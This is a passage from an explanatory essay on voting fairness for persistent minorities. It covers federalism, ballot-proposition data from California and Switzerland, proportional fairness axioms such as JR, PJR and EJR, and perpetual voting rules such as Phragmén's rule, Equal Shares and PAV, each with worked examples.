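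Federalism can do more. Suppose the 40 live in one region with 10 members of the 60, and each region decides 50 of the 100 questions for itself while the whole country votes on the other 50. The 40 then win the 50 regional questions instead of none. The 10 majority members in their region win the 50 national questions and lose the 50 regional ones. The 50 voters in the other region still win all 100. Total satisfaction rises from 6,000 to 7,500 because the two regions can choose different outcomes on the regional questions.

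The result depends on where people live. If the 40 are scattered so that each region has the same 60–40 split, they lose the regional votes too. According to Da Silva, Abizadeh thinks federalism is most likely to help when the minority lives in one territory, only one social division separates it from the majority, and nobody has informal power over other people's preferences. Da Silva sees a similar difficulty for city residents in the United States and Canada, whose values often differ from those of rural voters. They may form a persistent minority in state, provincial or national politics, and higher levels of government can override or withdraw their cities' powers.

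Christiano recommends partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation for persistent minorities, and notes that international law prescribes similar remedies for indigenous peoples. Anyone who proposes these remedies accepts that an equal vote on every question is not always enough. The remedies are of little use to groups that must reach one decision together, such as a department filling a single post or a country setting its defence policy. Da Silva notes that Abizadeh and Saunders also favour lottery voting, which does not require the minority to live in one place.

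### How often the same people lose

Californians vote directly on many laws, and researchers have used the results to see whether racial and ethnic minorities usually lose. In *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, Hajnal, Gerber and Louch examined the outcomes of California's ballot propositions since 1978. In *Are There Winners and Losers?*, a report for the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), Hajnal and Louch studied 20 years of voting patterns. According to PPIC, they measured how often voters from each group were on the winning side, how far white and nonwhite interests differed and how united each group was.

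In PPIC's figures, the gaps were large on propositions that focused on minorities, such as those on illegal immigration, affirmative action and bilingual education.

| Group | Voted for the winning side on minority-focused propositions |
|---|---|
| White voters | nearly 64% |
| African American voters | 57% |
| Asian American voters | 48% |
| Latino voters | 32% |

Hajnal and colleagues found that minorities, and Latinos in particular, regularly lose on a small number of racially targeted propositions, but they concluded that critics had overstated the harm done by direct democracy. *Who loses in direct democracy?* (2012) disputes part of this. It compared Black, Latino and Asian voters with otherwise similar white voters across all California propositions, and found that minority voters were 2 to 5 percentage points less likely to be on the winning side. Excluding racially targeted propositions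 did not close the gap, because minority voters also lost more often on subjects such as housing, health, taxes and transport.

The studies disagree about whether the disadvantage extends to ordinary propositions, but even the less favourable estimate, a gap of 5 points, is far smaller than the gap in the 60–40 example. It means about five fewer wins in 100 votes, compared with 100 fewer for the bloc of 40. Even on the minority-focused propositions, about a third of Latino voters were on the winning side, so Latinos did not vote as a single bloc.

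A group's average win rate can hide persistent losers, however. If half the members won every vote and the other half lost every vote, the average would be 50%, the same as if a coin toss decided whether each member won or lost. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same voters over many ballots.

*Direct Democracy*, a study of Switzerland's multilingual cantons, warns that referendums in an ethnically divided society can leave a minority permanently outvoted. Switzerland is a natural place to look for such a minority. German speakers make up 62% of the population and French speakers 23%, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Swiss Democracy Passport* (2021). Swiss citizens voted on 531 national proposals between 1848 and 2004, according to *Direct Democracy*.

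Social Report's *Regional voting differences* compares the percentage of yes votes in the German- and French-speaking regions. The table shows how often the gap fell within each range.

| Gap in yes votes | 1981–1989 | 1990–1999 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 63.6% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| 10–15 points | 20.0% | 21.0% | 24.7% |
| 15–20 points | 9.1% | 13.0% | 9.6% |
| Over 20 points | 7.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

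These figures limit how often French speakers could have been outvoted, though they do not measure how often it happened. If only these two language groups voted, in proportion to their shares of the population, a 10-point gap would put the French-speaking region about 7 points from the national result. Its majority could then lose only if the national vote was closer than about 57 to 43. In each period, the gap was under 10 points in more than half the votes, so in most votes French speakers could be outvoted only when the country was fairly evenly divided.

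The regions sometimes reached opposite results, as in the 1980 vote on compulsory seat belts. But Swissinfo reports that language has often mattered less in recent votes, while a divide has grown between the large cities and French-speaking Switzerland on one side and the German-speaking suburbs and countryside on the other. French speakers who lose on one question may therefore find allies in Zurich on the next, much as Miller's argument suggests.

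Losing also affects people's attitudes to democracy. In *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* (1997), Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared citizens of eleven European countries and found that people whose parties were out of government were more satisfied with democracy in countries with power-sharing institutions than in majoritarian ones. This supports the concern about excluded minorities only indirectly, because a party may be out of government for one term or for thirty years.

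The Californian figures suggest that the assumption of independent opinions fails much more on minority-focused propositions than on ordinary ones. On ordinary propositions, the estimated gap of 2 to 5 points is no larger than the differences that chance often produces between two voters' records over 100 votes. Over a longer series, though, chance differences shrink as a percentage, while a gap due to group membership does not. On minority-focused propositions, the gap between white and Latino voters was about 32 points. If Latino voters also care more about those propositions than about the others, a simple count of wins understates their losses.

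## What a fair share of many decisions is

Christiano's minimum of influence does not determine how many of the 100 questions the bloc of 40 should win. Researchers in fair division and voting theory have proposed more precise standards, some for individual voters and some for groups.

### A share for each person

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2017), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, describe a couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to have dinner. Alice likes Italian food but not Indian, and Bob likes Indian but not Italian. If dinner is the only decision, one of them has to lose. But if they are also seeing a film, Bob may agree to Italian food in return for choosing the film.

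In their model, each voter puts a value on every option, and the voter's utility is the sum of the values of the winning options. Approval ballots are the special case in which every value is 1 or 0. A voter's proportional share is 1/*n* of the utility the voter would get by deciding every question alone, where *n* is the number of voters.

Suppose Dana and two housemates have six questions to settle. Her favourite options are worth 10, 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 to her, and all other options are worth nothing. She would get 30 if she decided all six questions, so her proportional share is a third of that, or 10.

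No rule can always give everyone a proportional share. If Alice and Bob decide only on dinner and want different foods, each one's proportional share is half the value of their favourite food, but one of them gets nothing.

The round robin share is a weaker standard, based on housemates taking turns to pick any open question and decide it. Dana's round robin share is the utility she can be sure of if she goes last and gains nothing from the others' choices. The others settle two questions before her first turn, so at least one of her three most valuable questions is still open, and it is worth at least 6. The one question left for her second turn is worth at least 1, so her round robin share is 7. In general, the share is the sum of the *n*th, 2*n*th, 3*n*th and so on of the voter's values, ranked from highest to lowest.

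For the pessimistic proportional share, Dana still decides two of the six questions, but they are the two she cares about least, which gives her 2 + 1 = 3. Taking turns always gives every voter at least their round robin share, which is never smaller than their pessimistic share, so a group can always meet both standards.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider a test called proportionality up to one issue. An outcome passes if each voter could reach a proportional share by changing the result of a single question. Taking turns always passes, but very unequal outcomes can pass too. Even if Dana lost all six questions, changing the one worth 10 to her would give her a proportional share.

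Taking turns also misses compromises. Suppose two people face two questions, and each person's favourite option is worth 1 to that person and 0 to the other. If each decides one question, each gets 1. If both questions also have a compromise worth 2/3 to each person, choosing the compromises would give each 4/3. Some other rules guarantee the round robin share without missing such improvements.

The proportional share has a different weakness when a voter's worst options are still worth something. Suppose two people decide two questions, and one of them values the better option on each at 10 and the worse at 9. Her proportional share is 10, but even her worst package gives her 18. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) proposes a standard called general fair share, under which each of *n* voters should get at least 1/*n* of the way from their worst package to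 their best. In the example, that is halfway from 18 to 20, or 19.

None of these standards guarantees much to the bloc of 40. With 100 voters and 100 yes/no questions, each voter's proportional share is a single question, so one win for the 40 gives every member a full share. With 50 questions, each voter's round robin share is zero. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their standards are most interesting when there are at least as many questions as voters. Each share is calculated for a single voter, without considering that one decision can satisfy 40 people at once.

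### Envy when everyone gets the same outcome

A common standard of fairness for dividing goods is envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's goods to their own. When everyone shares the same outcome, every outcome meets this standard. If Alice swapped places with Bob at the Italian restaurant, she would still be eating Italian food. Even the package in which the 60 win every question is therefore envy-free.

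*Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) adapts the idea by using a consequence of envy in the division of goods. If Alice prefers Bob's goods to her own, then adding his goods to hers would more than double her utility and hurt only Bob. The same comparison applies to a shared outcome, where Alice has a complaint involving Bob if some other package would more than double her utility without making anyone except Bob worse off.

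If Bob chooses both the restaurant and the film, Alice gets nothing and has a complaint. If each chooses one, and the two decisions matter equally to Alice, getting her way on both would only double her utility, so she has no complaint.

The individual version does not help the 40, because any change in their favour hurts 60 people rather than one. Ebadian and colleagues therefore extend it to groups. The required improvement, previously a factor of two, becomes the number of people in both groups divided by the number in the complaining group. For the 40 against the 60, it is 100/40, or 2.5. The 40 have a complaint if they win fewer than 40 questions, since winning all 100 would multiply their wins by more than 2.5. Likewise, the 60 have a complaint if they win fewer than 60. Only a division of 60 wins to 40 gives neither side a complaint.

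A group cannot always avoid such complaints. In a single decision about dinner, the loser gets nothing but would have gotten something from the other choice, and no multiple of zero makes up the difference. Ebadian and colleagues prove that a complaint-free outcome exists if the set of possible outcomes meets two mathematical conditions. The more important one, roughly, is that for any mixture of two possible outcomes, some possible outcome is at least as good for everyone. Decisions about how to divide a budget often meet this condition, but a choice between two restaurants does not.

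### Shares for groups that agree

Another approach starts from groups of voters and their approval ballots. A group agrees on a question if all its members approve at least one option in common. If a group *S* with |*S*| members agrees on *k* questions, its claim is *k* × |*S*|/*n*, rounded down. If a quarter of the voters agree on 12 questions, they have a claim to 3 of them. If they agree on only 10, the formula gives 2.5, which rounds down to a claim of 2.

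Any group of voters who approve the same options can have a claim, so libertarians and Bolsheviks, whom Abizadeh's argument leaves out, have claims on the same terms as linguistic minorities.

Three axioms set different conditions for meeting a group's claim. Chandak and colleagues credit Bulteau and colleagues with adapting the first two from committee elections to series of decisions, and added the third themselves.

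| Axiom | What a group with a claim to *c* questions must get |
|---|---|
| Justified representation (JR) | If *c* is at least 1, some member approves the outcome of at least one question |
| Proportional justified representation (PJR) | On at least *c* questions, some member approves the outcome, though not necessarily the same member each time |
| Extended justified representation (EJR) | At least one member approves the outcomes of at least *c* questions |

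Each axiom also has a weak form, which applies only to groups that agree on every question. If a quarter of the voters agree on 12 of 48 questions, they have a claim to 3 decisions under the full axioms and none under the weak forms. If they agree on all 48, they have a claim to 12 under both.

In the 60–40 example, the blocs have claims to 60 and 40 questions. Members of each bloc vote identically, so a question that satisfies one member satisfies them all. PJR and EJR therefore both require exactly 60 wins for the larger bloc and 40 for the smaller.

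PJR and EJR can differ when some members of a group approve options that the rest of the group does not. Chandak and colleagues give an example with four voters and eight questions.

| | Questions 1–6 | Questions 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b | a, b |
| Voter 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Voter 3 | d | e |
| Voter 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate and both approve *a* on all eight questions, so they have a claim to four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 are the other half but agree on only six questions, so they have a claim to three.

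The package *b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f* satisfies PJR. Voter 1 approves the first two outcomes and voter 2 approves the next two, so four questions have an outcome that at least one of them approves. But the package violates EJR, because each of them has a satisfaction of only 2 and EJR requires one of them to reach 4. The package *d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a* satisfies EJR and gives all four voters a satisfaction of 4.

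EJR guarantees the full claim to only one member of a group, but it applies to smaller groups too. Suppose 40 out of 100 voters agree on all 100 questions, though their ballots are not identical. At least one of them has a satisfaction of 40 or more. The remaining 39 also agree on everything, so one of them has at least 39. Repeating this down to the last member gives the group an average satisfaction of at least 20.5.

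No rule can always guarantee every member of a group the group's full claim. Suppose four voters decide two questions and each approves the same outcomes on both. Voter 1 approves *x*, *y* and *z*, voter 2 only *x*, voter 3 only *y* and voter 4 only *z*. Voter 1 forms a pair with each of the others, and each pair has a claim to one question. Giving every member of each pair a win would require choosing *x*, *y* and *z* once each, but there are only two questions.

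### Why the claims cannot be much larger

Chandak and colleagues prove that, for any set of ballots, at least one package satisfies EJR. A critic might still find the claims too small and ask why a group that makes up a third of the voters shouldn't get a third of all the questions, even if its members agree on only a few.

In *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025) define stronger versions of the axioms, with claims based on the total number of questions, and show that even the strong version of JR can be impossible to satisfy. In their example, 12 voters decide six questions. On the first, they split into three blocs of four, and each bloc approves a different option. On the other five, every voter approves a different option.

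Any two members of the same bloc make up a sixth of the voters and agree on the first question. A sixth of six questions is one, so strong JR requires at least one of them to win a question. But the first decision satisfies at most four voters, and the other five satisfy one each, so at least three voters win nothing. If one bloc won the first question, the voters who win nothing all come from the other two blocs, so at least two of them share a bloc, which violates strong JR. If no bloc won it, even more voters win nothing, and again two of them share a bloc. Ordinary JR avoids the problem because two voters who agree on one question have a claim of only 2/12, which rounds down to zero.

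Another way to strengthen the axioms is to let slightly smaller groups make the same claims. Chandak and colleagues prove that, however small the reduction, sometimes no set of decisions can meet all of these claims. A simplified version of their construction has 100 voters and 10 questions. A group that agrees on all 10 normally needs 10 members to claim one question. Suppose nine were enough, and each question had a separate option for every possible set of nine voters, approved by exactly those nine. The ten decisions would then satisfy at most 90 voters, and any nine of the remaining voters would agree on every question but have won nothing.

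This example needs about 1.9 trillion options on each question, so it is weak evidence about ordinary votes, where a package that meets the stronger standard may well exist. But Chandak and colleagues also prove that no online or semi-online rule always finds such a package when there is one.

### Yes/no questions

A group can claim more when every question has only two options. According to Chandak and colleagues, Freeman, Kahng and Pennock showed in 2020 that a group can then receive its share of all the questions, in the sense of PJR, if it agrees on at least that many. If a quarter of the voters agree on 12 of 48 yes/no questions, they have a claim to 12 decisions instead of 3.

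Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, distinguish two corresponding versions of EJR. Agreement-EJR counts only the questions on which the group agrees, while the stronger cohesiveness-EJR uses the total number of questions.

The larger PJR claim is easier to meet than it looks. If nobody abstains and the members of a group disagree on a yes/no question, at least one of them approves whichever outcome is chosen. The quarter that agrees on 12 questions disagrees on the other 36, so on each of those 36 at least one member, not always the same one, approves the outcome. This is three times what the claim requires, but any particular member may approve few of those outcomes.

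The guarantee matters more for groups that nearly always vote together. If the quarter agreed on 40 of the 48 questions, it would get only 8 wins from the questions that split it and would need 4 more from the other 40. If it agreed on all 48, it would need 12 wins from those.

### Groups that agree only in part

JR, PJR and EJR favour people who agree with one another. Forty voters who always approve the same option have a large claim to representation, while forty who lose just as often but all want different things may have none. Critics can object that the second group has as much reason to complain about losing.

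One reply is that a single decision can satisfy 40 people only if they all approve the winning option. If they all want different things, satisfying each of them once takes 40 decisions, and other voters may lose on each. The claims reflect this difference, and the example with 12 voters shows what can go wrong if they do not.

This reply works better for groups whose members have nothing in common than for groups that partly agree. Suppose three friends are among nine voters deciding six questions. On each question, two of the friends approve the same option and the third approves a different one, with each friend differing from the other two on two questions. Each pair therefore agrees on two questions, which gives it a claim of 4/9, and each friend alone has a claim of 6/9. These claims all round down to zero, so EJR guarantees the friends nothing.

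Yet the friends are a third of the voters and could reasonably expect to decide two of the six questions. Whichever two they got, they could choose the pair's option on one and the third friend's option on the other, so that each friend won once. Full justified representation (FJR), which Phillips and colleagues adapted to series of decisions, therefore requires at least one of the friends to win at least once. In general, suppose a group decided its proportional number of questions but could not choose which ones. FJR requires at least one member to win as often in the actual outcome as the group could then guarantee every member.

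Phillips and colleagues also adapted an axiom called EJR+, which gives some credit for partial agreement. Suppose six of ten voters approve the same option on one question, and on each of four other questions, four of the six, not necessarily the same four each time, approve a common option. At least four members agree on each of the five questions, and 4 × 5/10 = 2. EJR+ therefore requires that either some member of the group have a satisfaction of at least 2 or the question on which all six agree be decided as they want. EJR would give the six together no claim, because they all agree on only one question. Phillips and colleagues prove that a package satisfying EJR+ always exists, and that one satisfying FJR does too.

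Even these axioms allow some very unequal outcomes. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) gives an example with five voters and three questions.

| Question | Voters who approve *a* | Voters who approve *b* | Voters who approve *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 5 |

If *c* wins every time, voter 5 has a satisfaction of 3 and the other four voters have none. This outcome satisfies both EJR+ and FJR, although choosing the option with the most approvals would never produce it. The four never all agree, so EJR+ guarantees them nothing as a group. Their proportional share is two questions, and no two decisions can satisfy all four of them, so FJR guarantees them nothing either. Pairs among them agree on too few questions to be guaranteed anything.

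Teh proposes a stronger axiom, FJR+, which rules out this outcome. It is based on the largest number of group members who approve the same option on each question. The sum of these numbers, divided by the number of voters, is the group's claim. For voters 1 to 4, the claim is (2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1.2, so at least one of them must win at least once. If the claim is a whole number, the axiom sometimes requires one fewer win.

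A package satisfying FJR+ always exists, and Teh gives efficient methods for finding one and for checking whether a proposed package satisfies it. But checking JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. The difference matters if, as Christiano argues, people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals.

FJR+ still guarantees little to a voter whose choices nobody else shares. It ensures that this voter wins only the number of questions divided by the number of voters, rounded down, which equals the round robin share for someone who values every question equally. In a group of 100 voters, that is one win in 100 questions.

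## Rules that keep account of past decisions

JR, PJR and EJR are tests for a finished package. A group also needs a rule that produces packages that can pass them. Proportional rules do this by giving more influence over the next decision to people who have often lost.

### Weighting ballots by past satisfaction

Martin Lackner named this approach perpetual voting in his 2020 paper *Perpetual Voting*. He imagines five friends who have dinner together every week. Three always want French food and two always want Indian, so under majority rule they would eat French food every time. Lackner thinks it would clearly be fairer to choose French food 60% of the time and Indian 40%.

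One of his rules, Perpetual PAV, gives each ballot a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the voter's satisfaction so far. A voter's ballot has a weight of 1 before any wins, 1/2 after one win, and 1/3 after two. The option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins.

Perpetual Consensus gives every voter a starting weight of 1 and adds 1 after each decision. It then subtracts a total equal to the number of voters, split evenly among the winning option's supporters. Voters whose weight has fallen to zero or below have no influence, and lose no more weight, until it is positive again.

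The table shows the total weight behind French and Indian food under each rule, with the fourth week's tie going to Indian food.

| Week | Perpetual PAV (French–Indian) | Winner | Perpetual Consensus (French–Indian) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–2 | French | 3–2 | French |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Indian | 1–4 | Indian |
| 3 | 1.5–1 | French | 4–1 | French |
| 4 | 1–1 | Indian | 2–3 | Indian |
| 5 | 1–0.67 | French | 5–0 | French |

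Both rules choose French food three times and Indian food twice. Under Perpetual Consensus, every weight is back to 1 after the fifth week and the cycle starts again.

A third rule, Perpetual Quota, weights each voter by how far their satisfaction falls below a target. On every question, the target grows by the share of voters who support the most popular of the options that voter supports. The target of each friend who likes French food grows by 0.6 a week. In the second week it is 1.2, and since this friend has already won once, the weight is 0.2. Each friend who likes Indian food has a target of 0.8 and no wins, so the weight is 0.8 and Indian food wins.

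Lackner also asks how long a voter can go without a win, which he calls a dry spell. Perpetual PAV does not limit the length of dry spells. Suppose three colleagues agree on 100 minor questions, and then one of them disagrees with the other two on everything. All three start the dispute with a weight of 1/101. The pair outvotes the third colleague until their weights have halved, which takes another 101 questions. Without the 100 unanimous decisions, the third colleague's weight would have equaled the pair's combined weight after a single loss.

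Perpetual Consensus largely avoids this problem. If all voters have positive weights and agree on a question, each voter's weight rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so the weights stay the same. Of the eight rules Lackner analyzes, it is the only one that limits dry spells, is unaffected by unanimous decisions and gives fixed blocs proportional shares.

The limits on losing streaks are loose in large groups. With five voters, Perpetual Consensus ensures that no voter loses ten times in a row, but with 100 voters Lackner's bound rules out only streaks of 2,575 or more losses. Perpetual Reset, which returns a voter's weight to 1 after every win and otherwise raises it by 1, ensures that no voter in a group of 100 loses 198 times in a row. But it does not always give fixed blocs proportional shares.

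### Three rules on the same ballots

Chandak and colleagues take three rules for electing committees and adapt them to series of decisions. Suppose three voters decide six questions. Voters 1 and 2 always approve *a*, and voter 3 always approves *b*. Majority rule chooses *a* all six times, while a proportional outcome would be *a* four times and *b* twice.

**Sequential Phragmén** is an online rule based on a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for parliamentary elections. Each decision carries a load of 1, which the rule spreads over supporters of the winning option. If a set of supporters shares the load equally in total, each of them ends up with

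(1 + the sum of their existing loads) / (the number of supporters sharing).

The rule chooses the option for which this figure is lowest. In the example, the tied second and fifth questions go to *a*.

| Question | Load per supporter if *a* wins | Load per supporter if *b* wins | Winner | Loads of voters 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | *a* | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | *a* | 1, 1, 0 |
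| 3 | 3/2 | 1 | *b* | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 2 | *a* | 3/2, 3/2, 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | *a* | 2, 2, 1 |
| 6 | 5/2 | 2 | *b* | 2, 2, 2 |

Some supporters may take none of the load. If three voters with loads of 0, 0 and 3 all approve an option, the first two take 1/2 each and the third takes nothing.

**The Method of Equal Shares**, which Peters and Skowron introduced for committees in 2020, is semi-online. Every voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs the number of voters divided by the number of questions, which is 3/6 = 1/2 here. Supporters of an option split its cost equally, except that nobody pays more than they have left. The option with the lowest price per supporter wins.

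| Question | Price per supporter of *a* | Price per supporter of *b* | Winner | Budgets of voters 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | *a* | 3/4, 3/4, 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | *a* | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | *a* | 1/4, 1/4, 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | *a* | 0, 0, 1 |
| 5 | cannot afford it | 1/2 | *b* | 0, 0, 1/2 |
| 6 | cannot afford it | 1/2 | *b* | 0, 0, 0 |

Equal Shares gives each bloc the same share of decisions as Phragmén's rule, but the minority has to wait. With blocs of 60 and 40 voters and 100 questions, the larger bloc wins the first 60 questions and the smaller one wins the last 40. If the group broke up after 60 questions, the smaller bloc would have won nothing.

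**Proportional Approval Voting (PAV)** is an offline rule based on an 1895 proposal by the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele. A voter with satisfaction *s* contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*s* to a package's score, and the package with the highest total wins.

| Questions won by *a* | Questions won by *b* | Score of voters 1 and 2, each | Score of voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.45 | 0 | 4.90 |
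| 5 | 1 | 2.28 | 1 | 5.57 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.08 | 1.50 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 5.50 |

Each further win adds less to a voter's score, so a large group eventually gains less from another win than a small group would lose. A fifth win for *a* would add 1/5 for each of its two supporters, or 0.4 in total, but voter 3 would lose 0.5.

Perpetual PAV's weight of 1/(1 + *s*) is the amount a voter's next win would add to this score. On each question, the rule therefore chooses the option that adds most to the score immediately, whereas PAV compares whole packages of decisions. A rule that works this way can violate even weak PJR.

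### Why Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR

Suppose 40 of 100 voters agree on all 100 questions, which gives them a claim to outcomes they approve on 40 of them. To see why Phragmén's rule must meet this claim, imagine that at least one of the 40 voters approves the outcome on fewer than 40 questions.

1. Members of the group take on load only when they approve the winner, so together they carry at most 39.
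2. On any question, the group could therefore have had an option that all its members approve, with a load of at most (39 + 1)/40 = 1 for each of them.
3. The rule always picks the option with the lowest resulting load. So when the group loses, none of the other 60 voters who take on load ends up with more than 1.
4. The group's losses therefore add at most 60 to the loads of the other voters. But 39 wins would mean at least 61 losses, each with a load of 1, which is impossible.

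The same argument works for a group *S* with a claim to *c* of the *k* questions on which it agrees. If *S* won fewer than *c* of them, it would lose at least *k* − *c* + 1. The other *n* − |*S*| voters would each take on at most *c*/|*S*| from those lost questions. That totals at most *k* − *c*, which is less than the number of questions lost.

### Where the rules differ

Chandak and colleagues establish the following results.

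| Rule | What it uses | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Ballots so far | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal Shares | Ballots so far and the number of questions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PAV | All ballots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Phragmén's rule can divide a group's wins among its members so that none of them gets as many as the group's size justifies. In one of their examples, ten voters cast the same ballots on each of ten questions. Three approve *a* and *b*, four approve *a* and *c*, two approve *b* and *c*, and one approves only *b*. The rule alternates between *a* and *b*. The six voters who approve *c* have a claim to six questions, but each of them approves only five of the outcomes. PJR still holds, because each outcome is approved by at least one of the six.

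Equal Shares has trouble with groups that agree only early in the series. Suppose 100 voters decide ten questions. On the first seven, 70 voters approve *a* and the other 30 approve *b*. On the last three, the 70 approve *c*, while each of the 30 approves a different option. The 30 have a claim to two questions (7 × 30/100, rounded down).

Each decision costs 10, so the 70 pay 1/7 each and win the first seven questions, which uses up their budgets. The 30 still have a budget of 1 each, but they no longer agree on anything and none can pay 10 alone. The rule stops there, and most standard ways of completing the series give the last three questions to the 70 as well. The 30 then win nothing, which violates even JR.

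On the same ballots, the 30 win two of the first seven questions under Phragmén's rule and three under PAV. Equal Shares also satisfies PJR whenever it decides every question without stopping early. Every voter has then spent their whole budget on outcomes they approve, so any group has paid for its share.

PAV has the strongest guarantees because a package that violates EJR never has the highest score. If a group has too few wins, there is always a question where switching to the group's common option would raise the score. Finding the highest-scoring package is NP-hard, so it can take very long. But one can start with any package and keep changing single decisions as long as each change raises the score by a set minimum. This search finishes reasonably quickly, and Chandak and colleagues prove that its result also satisfies EJR. Phillips and colleagues show that a similar search finds packages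 satisfying EJR+, and that one can quickly check whether a given package does.

### What knowing the future is worth

A group that decides questions as they arise cannot use PAV. According to Chandak and colleagues, *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) proves that no semi-online rule can guarantee EJR.

Part of the difficulty is that a group's claim depends on how many questions its members agree on, which nobody knows until the series is over. Suppose everyone submits blank ballots after the seventh of ten questions. No group then gains a claim or a win from the last three questions, so the first seven outcomes must satisfy EJR on their own. Because the blank ballots could begin after any question, a semi-online rule that guaranteed EJR would have to satisfy it after every question, and knowing the total number of questions would not help.

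Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR after every question. EJR is harder to satisfy after every question because the wins must go to a single member of the group, and the rule must decide early questions before it is known which voters will later form a group with a larger claim.

Knowing the number of questions in advance does help groups that agree throughout, since Equal Shares can then guarantee them weak EJR. No one knows whether an online rule can do the same. Chandak and colleagues show that such a rule would also solve a major open problem about committee elections. A department that hires every year can therefore guarantee PJR, a committee with a fixed calendar can choose between guaranteeing PJR and weak EJR, and coalition parties negotiating a whole programme can guarantee EJR.

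### Ranked ballots

These rules need a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable options, which rankings don't provide. Hazon and colleagues avoid choosing one by requiring a single package to satisfy an axiom for every permitted choice of cutoffs. A rule's possible guarantees then depend on how freely the cutoffs may vary. The table gives their results for JR and PJR.

| Permitted cutoffs | Groups that agree on every question | Groups that agree on some questions |
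|---|---|---|
| The same for all voters and questions | Possible if the rule has the number of questions | Possible if the rule has all ballots in advance |
| The same for all voters, but may change between questions | Possible if the rule has the number of questions | Impossible to guarantee |
| Different for each voter and question | Impossible to guarantee | Impossible to guarantee |

No version of EJR can be guaranteed, even when all ballots are known in advance. Suppose two voters decide two questions. On both, one ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, and the other ranks *c* above *b* above *a*. If only first choices count as approved, each voter is entitled to an approved outcome on one question, so *a* and *c* must each win once. If the top two choices count, both voters approve *b* on both questions, so at least one of them must approve both outcomes. But neither does, because the first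 voter does not approve *c* and the second does not approve *a*.

A similar example shows why the number of questions matters. Four voters each have a different first choice, and all of them rank *x* second. If there are two questions, at least two voters do not get their first choice. If voters approve their top two choices, those two voters have a claim to one question, so *x* must win at least once. If there are four questions and only first choices count, each voter has a claim to one, so *x* must never win. The ballots on the first two questions are the same in both cases, so an online rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

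Future ballots can matter even when the number of questions is known. Hazon and colleagues imagine 16 voters in eight pairs deciding eight questions. On the first four questions, each pair has its own two favourite options, which its members rank in opposite orders. If each voter's top two options count as approved, a pair that keeps these rankings for all eight questions has a claim to one of them (8 × 2/16 = 1).

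The first four decisions can give at most four pairs a win. Suppose the pairs that have had a win switch to the same new ranking, with the first question's winner at the top, while the others keep their old rankings. At least four pairs still have no win, so they need all four remaining questions.

But in each pair with a win, one member's own first choice did not win. These four members now share a first choice on four questions. When only first choices count, that gives them a claim to one question (4 × 4/16), but no questions are left.

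A rule given all the ballots in advance could meet these claims with five decisions. One late win for the new common favourite would satisfy all the pairs that switched, and the other four pairs would need one win each. The semi-online rule uses its first four decisions to satisfy people whom one later decision could have satisfied together.

An online rule, which decides each question without knowing the later ones, can guarantee proportional shares to groups whose members always rank the same set of options above all others, even if they disagree about the order within the set. This weaker guarantee helps parties or factions, but it does little for people who share only a second choice.

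When each voter may have a different cutoff on each question, the simplest rule, serial dictatorship, has the best worst-case guarantee on PJR. Voters take turns getting their first choice. If the number of questions is a multiple of the number of voters, the rule meets every PJR claim. Otherwise, let *r* be the number of questions left over after the last complete cycle of the *n* voters. A group can then fall short of its claim by at most *r*(*n* − *r*)/*n* questions, rounded down. With 100 voters and 150 questions, that is 25. Hazon and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller shortfall for every set of rankings, even if it has all the ballots in advance.

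### How often one person must lose

PJR and EJR can leave an individual with few wins. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) ask whether a rule can ensure that nobody loses often.

If two people always want different restaurants, one of them must lose at least half the time. A low limit on how often any voter loses is therefore possible only if conflicts are rare. With two options, two voters conflict on a question when no option satisfies both. With *k* options, a set of up to *k* voters conflicts when no option satisfies all of them. The conflict number *C* is the largest number of questions on which any such set conflicts.

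Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that over *T* questions with *k* options each, some rule can keep every voter's losses to roughly *T*^(1−1/*k*) × *C*^(1/*k*), ignoring logarithmic factors. With two options, this is the square root of *T* × *C*. If the conflict number *C* stays small as *T* grows, the share of questions that any voter loses shrinks towards zero. No rule can guarantee losses that grow more slowly with *T*. With 200 voters, 10,000 yes/no questions and at most one conflict between any two voters, some ballots force someone to lose at least 50 times under any rule.

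Their proof does not yield a practical rule, but they also analyse a practical one with a somewhat weaker bound. Under that rule, each voter's weight increases by a small fixed percentage after every loss, and the group chooses the option that raises the total weight least.

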